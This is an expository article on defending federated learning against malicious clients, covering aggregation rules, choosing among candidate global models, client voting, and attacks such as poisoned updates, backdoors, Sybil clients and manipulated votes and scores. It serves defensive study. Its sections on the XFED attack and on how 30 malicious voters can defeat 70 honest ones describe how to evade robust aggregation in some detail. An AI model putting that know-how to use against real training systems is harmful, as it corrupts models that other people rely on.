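# Choosing among candidate global models in federated learning when some clients are malicious

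## How a federated server comes to choose between models

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the people or organisations holding it. A central server maintains the shared model, the *global model*. The *clients*, which may be phones, hospitals or banks, train on their own data and send the server only the results. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists uses of federated learning that include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank.

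The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot check whether a client's result came from honest training. Some clients may be malicious. Researchers call a client *Byzantine*, a term from the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing, if it may send anything, alone or in coordination with others. Much of the work on defending federated learning looks for a formula that limits the effect of what such clients send. In a smaller part of that work, the server keeps several versions of the global model, called *candidate models*, and chooses among them.

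### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure, which runs in rounds. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen client trains the model locally in many small steps. Each step adjusts the parameters to lower the *loss*, a measure of the model's error, on a batch of the client's own examples. The client then uploads either its new parameters or its *update*, the difference between the new parameters and the ones it received. The server aggregates these uploads into a new global model for the next round.

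For the last step McMahan and colleagues used *federated averaging*:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ clients take part, and client $k$ sends back the model $w_{t+1}^{k}$ and holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples across all clients. Suppose the model has a single parameter. If one client with 100 examples returns the value 2 and another with 300 returns 4, the new global value is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5. The server has to trust even the $n_k$ that each client reports. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that a client can overstate the size of its dataset to gain weight in the average.

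Averaging parameters works only because the clients start training from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged them. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original model. A server that keeps several global models with separate histories therefore cannot count on averaging them at the end and has to choose one.

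### Means, medians and one bad client

Suppose three clients send 1, 2 and 3 for some parameter, with equal weights. The mean and median are both 2. If the third client sends 300 instead, the mean rises to 101, while the median remains 2.

If the attacker knows that the other two clients will send 1 and 2, it can make the average exactly −50 by sending −153. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general result in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They showed that under any rule that adds up the clients' updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single malicious client can make the result any vector it likes. The median of 1, 2 and −153 is 1, a value that an honest client sent.

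An update crafted for this purpose, or trained on corrupted data, is a *poisoned update*. It can be part of an untargeted attack, which lowers accuracy overall, or a targeted attack, which changes the model's answers on particular inputs. The best-known targeted attack is the *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's answer on chosen inputs and normal answers elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with certain stickers on it for a speed-limit sign.

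The difference matters for any later choice between models, because a ruined model has a high loss on ordinary examples, while a well-made backdoor barely changes that loss. Protection against one kind of attack also does not carry over to the other. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a filtering defence that withstood three untargeted attacks fairly well on a set of clothing images, as long as fewer than half of the clients were malicious, but remained vulnerable to two backdoor attacks.

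The formula by which the server combines updates is its *aggregation rule*. Three rules come up again and again as replacements for the mean.

The *coordinate-wise median* treats each parameter separately and takes the middle of the values that clients sent for it. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, that middle value always lies within the range of the honest clients' values.

The *trimmed mean* also handles each parameter separately, but drops a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. The server needs some idea of how many clients are malicious to set the fraction. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the trimmed mean alongside the median in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

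Blanchard and colleagues introduced *Krum*, which selects one client's update and uses it unchanged. It chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server prepares for. Their proof requires that $2f + 2 < n$ and that honest updates vary little compared with the size of the true update.

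### Why a single model needs an honest majority

Each of these rules returns one model, and each needs more honest clients than malicious ones. To see why, suppose five of ten clients send +1 and the other five send −1. The right answer is +1 if the first five are honest and −1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, and nothing in them shows which clients are honest, so any rule gives the same output in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

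An aggregation rule's worst-case error can become large well before half the clients are malicious. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between its output and the average honest update to the variance of the honest updates. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, this ratio can be finite only if $n > 2f$, and even then it is at least $f/(n-2f)$. For 100 clients, this lower bound is 0.125 if 10 are malicious, 2 if 40 are, and 24.5 if 49 are. The same paper contains the first proof that MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the updates with the best Krum scores, is robust, although practitioners had preferred it to Krum for years.

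So an honest majority is necessary but far from sufficient. In *LiD-FL*, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on handwritten characters with 40% of the clients malicious. The attack merely reversed the sign of each malicious update, yet the coordinate-wise median ended at 5% accuracy. A server also cannot assume that most clients are honest. Where anyone may join, one attacker can register many fake identities in what is called a Sybil attack.

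There are two known ways for the server to cope when half or more of the clients are malicious. It can hold *trusted data*, a clean set of labelled examples, and use it to break the tie. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) do this in *FedGreed* and report tests with up to 80% of clients malicious. Or, as Liu and colleagues do, the server can keep a list of models, at least one of which should be sound, instead of returning a single model. With the ten clients above, a list of two can hold both +1 and −1, but somebody then has to choose between them.

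### Honest clients that look suspicious

Honest clients often disagree, contrary to what the symmetry argument assumes, because what one person types or photographs is not a fair sample of what everybody does. Such data is called *non-IID* ("not independent and identically distributed") or, more plainly, *differing client data*.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a toy example in which the median and Krum both ignore almost half of the clients, even though no client is attacking. An odd number of clients hold values that alternate between −1 and +1. With five clients, the values are −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, and the mean is −0.2. The median is −1, and Krum must also return −1 or +1, because it can only return a value that a client sent.

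The same thing happened with real images. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with 20 clients, all honest, making some digits much rarer than others. When the data was spread evenly across the clients, plain averaging reached 98.79% accuracy, Krum 97.95% and the median 97.72%. When the clients' data differed, averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.90% and the median to 80.36%. They attributed the losses to models that had learned only the two or three most common digits. Defending against an attack that did not occur reduced *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on ordinary inputs when no client attacks.

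An honest client with unusual data can look like a malicious one to the server. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) cites a lower bound showing that some error remains under any algorithm, in proportion to the fraction of clients that are malicious times the square of the spread among honest clients' gradients (the directions in which their data pull the model). The same problem arises when choosing between finished models. If clients judge candidates on their own data, an honest client with rare data may well reject a model that works for everyone else.

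### Where the candidates come from

Yue and colleagues tested several defences against several attacks on three tasks, and none was best in every case. This is one more reason for a server to keep several candidate models. One defence, which pulls stray updates back toward a running average of earlier rounds, failed completely against an attack built around the same kind of average.

The most direct candidates are the models that individual clients send back. Any of these could serve as the next global model, and Krum in effect chooses one. Kritharakis and colleagues extend the idea by having the server rank the clients' models by loss on its trusted data. The server starts with the best model and averages in the next best, one at a time, until the loss stops falling. *StratFL* (2026) also computes the loss of every client's model on data held by the server, and compares it with the previous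 global model's loss.

Candidates can also come from groups of clients, each of which trains its own global model. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) considers every possible group of a given size. With 100 clients and groups of 10, there are about 17 trillion groups, so a real server can train only a few of the models. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) either draws the groups at random or divides the clients into non-overlapping groups. With non-overlapping groups, three malicious clients can corrupt at most three models.

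In a third approach, the server applies several aggregation rules to the same set of client updates and gets a candidate from each, as Yue and colleagues do. In *FedStrategist* (2025), the server selects among the mean, the median and Krum in each round.

Finally, the candidates may be the new global model and the old one. In *BaFFLe* (2020), by Andreina, Marson and colleagues, clients use their own data to help decide whether the latest update is genuine. *CoSIFL* (2025) lets clients raise an alarm about the new model, and the server may then go back to the previous one. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server estimates the new model's loss from figures that clients report, and restores the last approved version if the loss has grown by more than a set factor.

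The server can only choose among the candidates it has, so their source limits how good the chosen model can be. If each candidate is trained by a single client, one honest client is enough to supply an honestly trained model, though that model may work only on the kind of data that client has. If each candidate is trained by a group of clients, at least one group must have no malicious members. If the candidates come from applying several aggregation rules to the same poisoned updates, all the rules may fail, and they probably will if most clients are malicious. Going back to the previous model is safe only if that model was clean, and the global model does not improve if the server keeps going back.

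### The three decisions

A designer therefore has to decide who makes the candidate models, who scores them, and how to choose one. Published schemes combine these decisions in quite different ways.

| Scheme | Who makes the candidates | Who scores them | How one is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kritharakis and colleagues | Clients; the server averages the best few | Server, on trusted data | Lowest loss |
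| Yue and colleagues, with trusted data | Server, one per aggregation rule | Server, on trusted data | Lowest loss |
| Liu and colleagues | One client per round, starting from a listed model | Clients, by vote | The model with fewest votes drops out; a list remains |
| *Fast, Private, and Protected* | Successive rounds | Clients, by reported loss | New model stands unless its loss rises too far |
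| Cao and colleagues | Groups of clients | Nobody | All stay; they vote on each input |

The second decision is difficult because a server that scores candidates itself needs trusted data resembling the clients' data, and federated learning is meant to work without the server having such data. Clients have the right data, but a malicious client can send a *poisoned vote*, meaning a false vote, ranking or score. How much harm this does depends on how the server combines the votes. The rule in *Fast, Private, and Protected* averages the losses that clients report, so one extreme value can distort the result, just as it can when a server averages updates.

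The words *worst* and *random* can be confusing here because they describe both what attackers do and what servers do. In the *Worst voting attack* of Liu and colleagues, malicious clients vote for the candidate with the highest validation loss (loss on examples held back from training). In their *Random voting attack*, malicious clients vote at random among all candidates except the best one. A server makes a *worst-case choice* when it picks the option whose result under the most harmful attack is best, and a *random choice* when it draws the option from a probability distribution. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024) describes a server that makes random choices, drawing a new aggregation rule every round so that attackers cannot predict it. Such a server could still face the Worst voting attack if it also let clients vote. The "worst"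 column in Liu and colleagues' results gives the lowest accuracy over six kinds of poisoned update and does not refer to voting.

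## What an attacker can do with updates and votes

When clients both train the candidate models and vote on them, a malicious client can submit a poisoned update that ends up in a candidate, then cast a poisoned vote to help that candidate win. The amount of harm depends on what the attacker controls and knows. A designer states assumptions about both in a *threat model*, and any claim of protection holds only under that threat model.

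### Writing down the threat model

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, set the share of malicious clients at 20%, a common benchmark in earlier work. Whether 20% is plausible depends on where the malicious clients come from. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe two lines of research. In one, the attacker takes over real devices, which is expensive, so the malicious share stays under 1%. In the other, the attacker creates fake clients, which it can run cheaply as phone emulators on a single machine, so the share can exceed 10%. They consider takeovers the relevant threat for Gboard and Siri, which have protections against fake accounts, and fake clients the relevant threat for less secure platforms. They also propose a hybrid attacker, who takes over a few real devices and uses their data to generate training examples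 for many fake clients. In a vote, the fake clients could also use these examples to help identify the good candidate and vote against it.

Fake identities can give an attacker more influence over votes than over training. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, one randomly drawn client trains in each round, but every client votes. An extra identity therefore adds a vote every round but only a small chance of being drawn to train. Some defences, such as *FedMAST* in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), require each client to keep a stable pseudonym. That lets the server follow a client's behaviour over time, but it doesn't stop one person from holding many pseudonyms.

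If the server polls only a sample of clients, the designer must also state how many of the sampled clients may be malicious. Marson and colleagues poll 10 clients per round and assume that most of the clients chosen in a round are honest. If 30% of a very large population is malicious, a random sample of 10 has at least five malicious clients about 15% of the time.

The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes collusion among clients from collusion between clients and the server. Client votes don't protect against a dishonest server, because the server counts them.

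Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule, as most work on defences does. It is prudent to assume that the attacker knows the selection rule too. An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum, for instance, can craft an update for Krum to select. Weak test attacks can make a defence look better than it is, and Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of 50 defence papers relied on simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels.

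*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) separates three levels of attacker knowledge: the attacker knows how many honest clients there are and what they upload, only how many there are, or neither. Even an attacker who sees no uploads can learn something about them late in training, when updates change little from round to round. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that a client can then subtract its own contribution from the global model to estimate the combined contribution of all the others.

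The attacker may control candidates, votes or both. If it controls only votes and every candidate is clean, it can at worst stop progress or make the server choose the weakest candidate. If it controls only candidates, it needs honest voters to choose its model.

| Assumption | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Clients | 100, all of whom vote |
| Malicious clients | 30, real or fake |
| Collusion | They agree on their votes; the server is honest |
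| Knowledge | They know the selection rule and which candidate is poisoned |
| Access to honest clients | They cannot alter or block honest updates or votes |
| Control | One of five candidates, and 30 votes |

### Attacking without coordination

Collusion is the hardest of these assumptions to meet in practice. In a system with a million clients, an attacker who controls 20% of them has to keep 200,000 devices in contact to make them send matching updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes this as impractical and examines what malicious clients can achieve if they never communicate. In its scenario, malware puts the same attack program on every malicious device. Each copy has access only to its own device's data and the global models that the server sends out, and it isn't given the aggregation rule.

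The program first trains honestly and obtains an ordinary update $\phi^b$. It then pushes this update backwards:

$$\phi^m = \phi^b - \mu\,\frac{\phi^b}{\lVert \phi^b \rVert}$$

The hard part is choosing $\mu$, the size of the push. A small push does little damage, but the server discards the update as an outlier if the push is too large. The program estimates a safe size from the global model's recent changes, by default over the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it computes the median change and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. It adds four times the MAD to the median and takes the length of the resulting vector as $\mu$. This works because the distance between successive global models roughly indicates the distance between honest clients' models once training has settled.

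Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with 20 of 100 clients malicious. Accuracy fell by 81 percentage points under both plain averaging and SignGuard, a defence that keeps the largest group of updates with similar proportions of positive and negative values. The resulting models were only slightly better than guessing among ten digits. The loss was 15 points with the trimmed mean and about 12 with either Multi-Krum or the median. With FLAME, which drops updates that lie too far from the global model, the loss was 79 points. It was only 2 points when the program used 100 times the MAD instead of four times, so the attack's effect on FLAME depends mostly on the careful sizing.

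The attack also works when fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. In a simulation on shopping records, where the server drew 1% of 10,000 clients each round, SignGuard lost about 22 points with 5% of clients malicious and about 73 with 20%.

The paper's claim that XFED beats existing attacks in almost all cases is slightly overstated. It holds up well for defences that filter out whole updates, but coordination still helps against the median. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, XFED lowered the median's accuracy by 26 points, while PoisonedFL, which coordinates fake clients, lowered it by 38.

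The best defence was FLTrust, which lost 7 points on the digits. Its server computes an update on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. FLTrust works less well when the trusted dataset is unbalanced. On the shopping records, when the share of trusted examples drawn from a single class rose from 10% to 90%, the loss under attack grew from 9 points to 17, and clean accuracy fell from 74% to 60%.

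In these results, the damage from the same attack ranged from 7 to 81 points depending on the aggregation rule, so a server that builds one candidate per rule can gain a lot by choosing well. But if clients choose by voting, malicious clients can attack the vote too, and this takes even less coordination than attacking through updates. The malware only needs a fixed instruction, such as the Worst voting attack's "vote for the candidate with the highest loss", and copies on devices with similar data will mostly pick the same candidate.

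### How 30 votes beat 70

A malicious voter may want to keep a poisoned candidate, remove a good one, or block progress by rejecting every new model. Blocking progress requires no poisoned update. If three rejections out of ten votes are enough to discard a model, three malicious voters can discard every new model, and the server keeps its current one. Marson and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack.

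It can be easy for a malicious minority to get a poisoned candidate chosen under plurality voting, in which each client has one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. Among the candidates offered to the 100 clients in the table, four are clean and about equally good, and the fifth is poisoned and visibly bad, so no honest client votes for it. The 70 honest clients all want a clean model, but small differences in their data lead them to vote for different ones.

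| Candidate | One vote per client | Approve any number |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 18 | 70 |
| Clean B | 18 | 70 |
| Clean C | 17 | 70 |
| Clean D | 17 | 70 |
| Poisoned | **30** | 30 |

If each client has one vote, the poisoned model wins even though 70% of voters consider it the worst candidate, because those voters split their votes among the clean models. If clients can instead approve any number of candidates, and honest clients approve every model that works for them, each clean model gets 70 votes and the poisoned one loses by a wide margin.

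In general, suppose a fraction $b$ of the voters is malicious and the honest voters split evenly over $k$ clean candidates. The poisoned candidate wins the single-vote count if

$$b > \frac{1-b}{k}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b > \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If 100 clients vote and the honest votes split evenly among the clean models, 30 malicious clients voting for the same bad model lose to two clean models with 35 votes each, but beat three with 23 or 24 each. With ten clean models, 10 malicious clients are enough, because each clean model gets only nine votes. A server that keeps more candidates for safety therefore makes this kind of vote less safe. An attacker who controls some of the training could also split the honest vote deliberately by submitting near-copies of a good model.

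Under approval voting, a clean model needs 31 of the 70 honest approvals to beat the poisoned one, and it may not get them if clients' data differ so much that each model works well for only a few clients. The malicious voters can also break ties. If all four clean models have 70 approvals, the malicious voters can make the weakest one win by adding their 30. This does little damage if the four are similar in quality, but a lot more if honest clients have approved models that are merely passable.

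### False votes and false scores

A false vote changes a count by only one, but votes don't show how much better one model is than another. To get that information, a server could ask clients to report each candidate's loss on their own data and pick the candidate with the lowest average. However, a single false report, like a poisoned update, can move an average by any amount. If 99 clients truthfully report a loss of 0.2 and one reports 1,000, the average rises to about 10.2, which makes an excellent model look useless.

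Most losses cannot go below zero, so a malicious client can raise a good model's average loss without limit, but it can lower a bad model's average only by reporting zero. One malicious client among 100 can therefore get any candidate rejected, though it can barely improve a bad candidate's average. It can still get that candidate chosen by reporting very high losses for all the others. Forcing every score into a fixed range limits this influence. If scores run from 0 to 1, one client in 100 can move the average by at most 0.01, and thirty can move it by at most 0.3.

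The median resists absurd scores just as it resists absurd updates, but it can fail when honest clients disagree. Suppose 35 honest clients give a model 0.2 and 35 give it 0.8. One additional voter can make the median either 0.2 or 0.8 by reporting the same score as half the honest clients. A voting rule is *Lipschitz resilient* if, roughly, one voter can shift the result only in proportion to its voting weight. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that neither the mean nor the median has this property.

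Attackers can also report false but plausible losses to avoid being filtered out. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests a defence that gives clients more influence if they report low losses. In the test, 40% of the 200 clients reversed their updates and reported losses between the honest average and one standard deviation below it. Losses more than about 1.5 to 2 standard deviations below the average would have been easy to filter out. The false reports delayed the collapse of the malicious clients' influence from about round 22 to about round 28. They could not make up for the reversed updates indefinitely, because the defence also checks whether each client's update points in the same direction as the others. A server that received only the reported losses could not have checked them.

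### Distorting scores that the server computes honestly

Even if the server computes every score itself, a client can influence the scores through its update. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) shows this for *contribution scores*, which estimate how much each client has improved the global model and may determine its share of the profit. The simplest is the *leave-one-out* score. For client $k$, it is the quality of the model built from all clients' updates minus the quality of the model built without client $k$'s update.

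$$\mathrm{LOO}(k) = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } k)$$

An attacker can change another client's score because every client's update affects both terms, the loss with the target and the loss without it. Suppose the ideal value of a one-parameter model is 0, its loss is the squared distance from 0, and the server averages three clients' updates. The target sends +1, another honest client sends −1, and the third sends 0. The average is 0, and without the target it would be −0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the target scores 0.25. If the third client sends 2 instead, the average is 0.67 with the target and 0.5 without it. The target now appears to do harm and scores −0.19, though its update is the same. The attacker's own score also drops, from 0 to −0.44.

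Pejo and colleagues tested two such attacks with five clients on the leave-one-out score and on GTG, which averages a client's added value over many orders in which the clients could join. In the *Self Improvement* attack, a client computes the update that maximises its own score. On census data spread evenly over the clients, repeated attacks raised the attacker's leave-one-out score by 2,120% on average and its GTG score by 236%. These percentages are large because the honest scores were close to zero; the absolute gains were about 0.004. The attack also tended to improve the global model, so it is debatable whether it counts as an attack.

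In the *Targeted Decrease* attack, a client tries to lower a competitor's score. The attack worked best when clients' data differed, since an update that harms only one client is easier to find when that client's data is unusual. On census data spread evenly across clients, most of the changes were not statistically significant. In every case the attacker's own score fell more than the target's, and over many rounds the global model's loss grew so much that simple monitoring would reveal the attack.

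Both attacks assume that the attacker sees the honest updates before sending its own and has the server's validation data (all of it for Self Improvement, but only 1–3% for Targeted Decrease). These are strong assumptions, but the attacks are still a reason not to weight votes by contribution scores without further checks. A candidate's plain loss on fixed data is safer in this respect, because nothing other clients send can change it.

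### When honest clients vote for a backdoored model

In the cases so far, honest voters have recognised the poisoned candidate as bad, but they may well prefer it if it contains a backdoor. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) warns that a careful attacker's model can do as well on validation data as an honest client's.

If the fifth candidate in the 100-voter example is now slightly more accurate than the other four on everybody's data but also has a backdoor, it gets all 100 votes when each client has one vote. With approval voting it gets 100, and the clean models get 70. Honestly reported losses also favour it. No method of counting can help, because honest clients vote for the backdoored model. Clients can't simply test for the backdoor either, since, as Marson and colleagues note, only the attacker knows which inputs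 trigger it.

Clients can look for a backdoor's side effects. Marson and colleagues found that a newly inserted backdoor often raises the error rate on one or a few classes, even if overall accuracy barely changes, so their clients compare the new model's errors on each class with those of earlier models. In one test, the backdoor made a model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and none of the clients checking the model had such pictures. The attacker tuned its update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. With the data divided between clients and server in three different ways, clients voting together still caught every poisoned model in two cases and missed 11% in the other. A server checking alone missed one in three poisoned models in two of the three cases.

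The clients did better because the attacker could not see their data and so could not tune the backdoor to it. That advantage shrinks if the attacker's data resemble theirs, and it disappears if the backdoor changes the model's answers only on inputs that no honest client has.

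## Scoring candidates on the server

If the server scores the candidates itself instead of having clients vote, malicious clients can influence the choice only through the updates they send. If the server has trusted data, it can score each candidate by its loss on that data. Otherwise, it can compare the clients' updates with one another and pick one that is close to many others.

### Averaging the best few models

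FedGreed, the scheme of Kritharakis and colleagues, builds its candidates by averaging clients' models. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average loss of a model $x$ on the trusted examples. In each round, the server computes this loss for the $N$ models that clients return and ranks them, so that $x_{(1)}$ is the model with the lowest loss. It then forms $N$ candidates, the $j$-th of which is the average of the best $j$ models:

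$$\bar{x}_j = \frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j} x_{(i)}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, N$$

The new global model is the candidate with the lowest $f_S$. The first candidate is the best single client's model, and the last is the plain average of all the clients' models. Trying every subset of clients would be impractical, since 100 clients have about $10^{30}$ subsets.

For example, suppose the ideal value of a one-parameter model is 0 and the loss is the squared distance from 0. Three honest clients send 1, 2 and −3, and two malicious clients send 10 and −20.

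| Candidate | Model added | Its own loss | Average so far | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −3 | 9 | 0 | **0** |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 | −20 | 400 | −2 | 4 |

The server chooses the third candidate, which averages the three honest models and leaves out both poisoned ones. It did not need to know how many clients were malicious. Kritharakis and colleagues describe this full search over all $N$ in their text, but their printed algorithm stops as soon as the loss fails to fall. Here it would miss the third candidate and keep the first, with a loss of 1.

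A related method, from *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), does worse on this example. It splits the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and averages the models from the low-loss group. The grouping algorithm starts from the lowest and highest losses, here 1 and 400, and puts each client with the nearer one. The model with value 10 has a loss of 100, which is nearer to 1, so it joins the honest models and the average is 2.5. An attacker could exploit this by sending one model with a very high loss so that the server accepts another bad model with a lower loss.

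Both papers assume that the loss on trusted data tracks the true loss $f$. If the two never differ by more than $\delta$, then for FedGreed's choice $x^*$ and any honest client's model $x_h$:

$$f(x^*) \le f_S(x^*) + \delta \le f_S(x_h) + \delta \le f(x_h) + 2\delta$$

The chosen candidate does at least as well on the trusted data as the best single client's model, and therefore at least as well as any honest client's model. This guarantee requires only one honest client, whatever the others send. But it covers only average loss, and it ensures only that the candidate is as good as the best honest client's model.

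Kritharakis and colleagues tested FedGreed with ten clients on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Training lasted 50 rounds, and 3, 5 or 8 clients turned malicious at round 10. These clients either trained on flipped labels or added random noise to their updates. A parameter $a$ controlled how unevenly the classes were spread over the clients, with $a = 1$ for a mild skew and $a = 0.1$ for a strong one. The server's trusted data was half of each benchmark's test set, or 5,000 images. The average client in the CIFAR-10 experiment also had 5,000, so these tests provide little evidence about servers with small trusted datasets.

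The table gives FedGreed's average accuracy in per cent from the start of the attack. The figure in brackets is the best result among the mean, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Multi-Krum.

| Skew, attack, malicious clients | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, flipped labels, 8 of 10 | 52.5 (9.4) | 82.7 (1.8) | 96.8 (32.4) |
| Mild, noise, 8 of 10 | 32.8 (10.9) | 83.7 (10.0) | 96.9 (39.3) |
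| Strong, flipped labels, 8 of 10 | 17.4 (15.3) | 52.3 (11.5) | 67.9 (18.4) |
| Strong, noise, 3 of 10 | 10.2 (23.8) | 19.4 (79.8) | 95.5 (92.3) |

With a mild skew, FedGreed works very well even when most clients are malicious, and without an attack it stays within 1.5 points of plain averaging. In the last row, only three clients were malicious, yet FedGreed was no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and scored 60 points below Multi-Krum on clothing. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when the skew is strong, an honest client's model can itself do badly on the trusted data, so a noisy model may score just as well. The guarantee still holds, but it is of little use if the best honest client has seen only a few kinds of image.

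The attacks were also simple. The malicious clients did not coordinate, and none tried to craft an update that would score well on the server's data.

### One candidate per aggregation rule

The hybrid defence of Yue and colleagues gets its candidates by applying several aggregation rules to the same updates. If $w$ is the current global model, $f_j(\Delta)$ is the update that rule $j$ produces from the clients' updates $\Delta$, and $\eta_g$ is the server's step size, the server picks the rule

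$$j^* = \arg\min_j\; R\big(w - \eta_g f_j(\Delta);\, \mathcal{D}_0\big)$$

where $R$ is the loss on a small evaluation set $\mathcal{D}_0$. In other words, the server tries out each rule's result on its own examples and keeps the best one. It chooses afresh in every round, so it can switch rules when the attackers change tactics.

Yue and colleagues tested their hybrid defence with 30 clients over 100 rounds, using only 100 evaluation examples. With 30% to 50% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by well under 10 points, averaged over the attacks they tried on clothing images and CIFAR-10. The hybrid also worked when half of the malicious clients used one attack and half used another. FreqFed, which filters out the high-frequency part of each update and keeps the largest cluster of what remains, withstood each of those two attacks alone but failed when they were combined in this way.

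The extra computation is modest. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid took 1.33 seconds to run its rules one after another, compared with 0.30 seconds for Krum, and a server could run them in parallel. The server could also pick a rule at random, with higher odds for rules that score well on its data.

For servers without an evaluation set, Yue and colleagues propose a second version that feeds the results of the other rules into a final rule, FreqFed by default. It did about as well as the first version and sometimes better. Because this version doesn't test candidates to choose among them, the server has no further check if the final rule fails on the combined results.

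Yue and colleagues also built an attack, TrapSetter, designed to make all the rules fail at once. The attackers estimate the next global model from their own data, search near that estimate for a model with much lower accuracy, and craft updates that pull the average towards it. These updates are not unusually large or obviously reversed, so several rules can accept them at once. When at least 30% of clients were malicious, TrapSetter reduced the hybrid's accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than other attacks did.

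### Scoring each class separately

An average loss can hide a model's failure on one class, and it can make a client with rare but useful data look bad. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, tried to solve both problems by scoring clients' models class by class. The score of client $d$ is

$$S_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\max\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_k - L_{k,d})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k} + C s_1\right]$$

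Here $L_{k,d}$ is the loss of the client's model on trusted examples of class $k$, $\bar L_k$ is the average of that loss over clients, and $\bar L$ is the average over the whole trusted set. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the mean absolute deviation of the losses. With the paper's settings, $s_1 = C = 3$, an average client gets 9 points for each class. On a class the models already handle well, a client gets 12 points if its loss is one deviation below average, and none if it is three deviations above.

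The first factor increases the reward for classes on which the models perform worse. If a class has twice the average loss and $s_2 = 3$, the factor is 8, and a client that is one deviation better than average gets 33 points instead of 12. The server then averages the updates, weighted by their scores. In each round, it produces five candidate models, one with the current value of $s_2$ and four with other values, and keeps the value that gives the lowest loss on the trusted data.

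Valadi and colleagues report that training with FedVal still converged when 80% of clients were malicious. Multi-Krum failed at 40%, as did a rule that drops the 40% of updates with the highest losses. Dropping a fixed number of updates is fragile when the server samples clients, because some rounds will contain more malicious clients than average. FedVal also helped when honest clients had different data. On a set of handwritten characters in which lower-case letters are scarce, it raised accuracy on those letters from 32% under plain averaging to 53%.

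The defense needed little trusted data. On CIFAR-10, one example per class was enough to stop the untargeted attack, and 75 examples in total were enough to stop what Valadi and colleagues call a backdoor. However, their backdoor taught the model to label horses as deer, which any clean picture of a horse reveals. The result doesn't show whether 75 examples would be enough to stop a backdoor that needs a hidden trigger.

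### Choosing the update closest to its neighbours

Krum needs no trusted data. Written as a formula, the score that Blanchard and colleagues give client $i$'s update $V_i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $V_i$, and the lowest score wins.

Two colluding clients can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose that five honest clients send 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and two malicious clients send 99 and 20. The 99 raises the average of all seven values to 20, and the average minimises the total squared distance, so the client that sent 20 wins. Krum with $f = 2$ adds up only the squared distances to each update's three nearest neighbours. The value 3 then scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and wins, while 20 scores 144 + 225 + 256 = 625.

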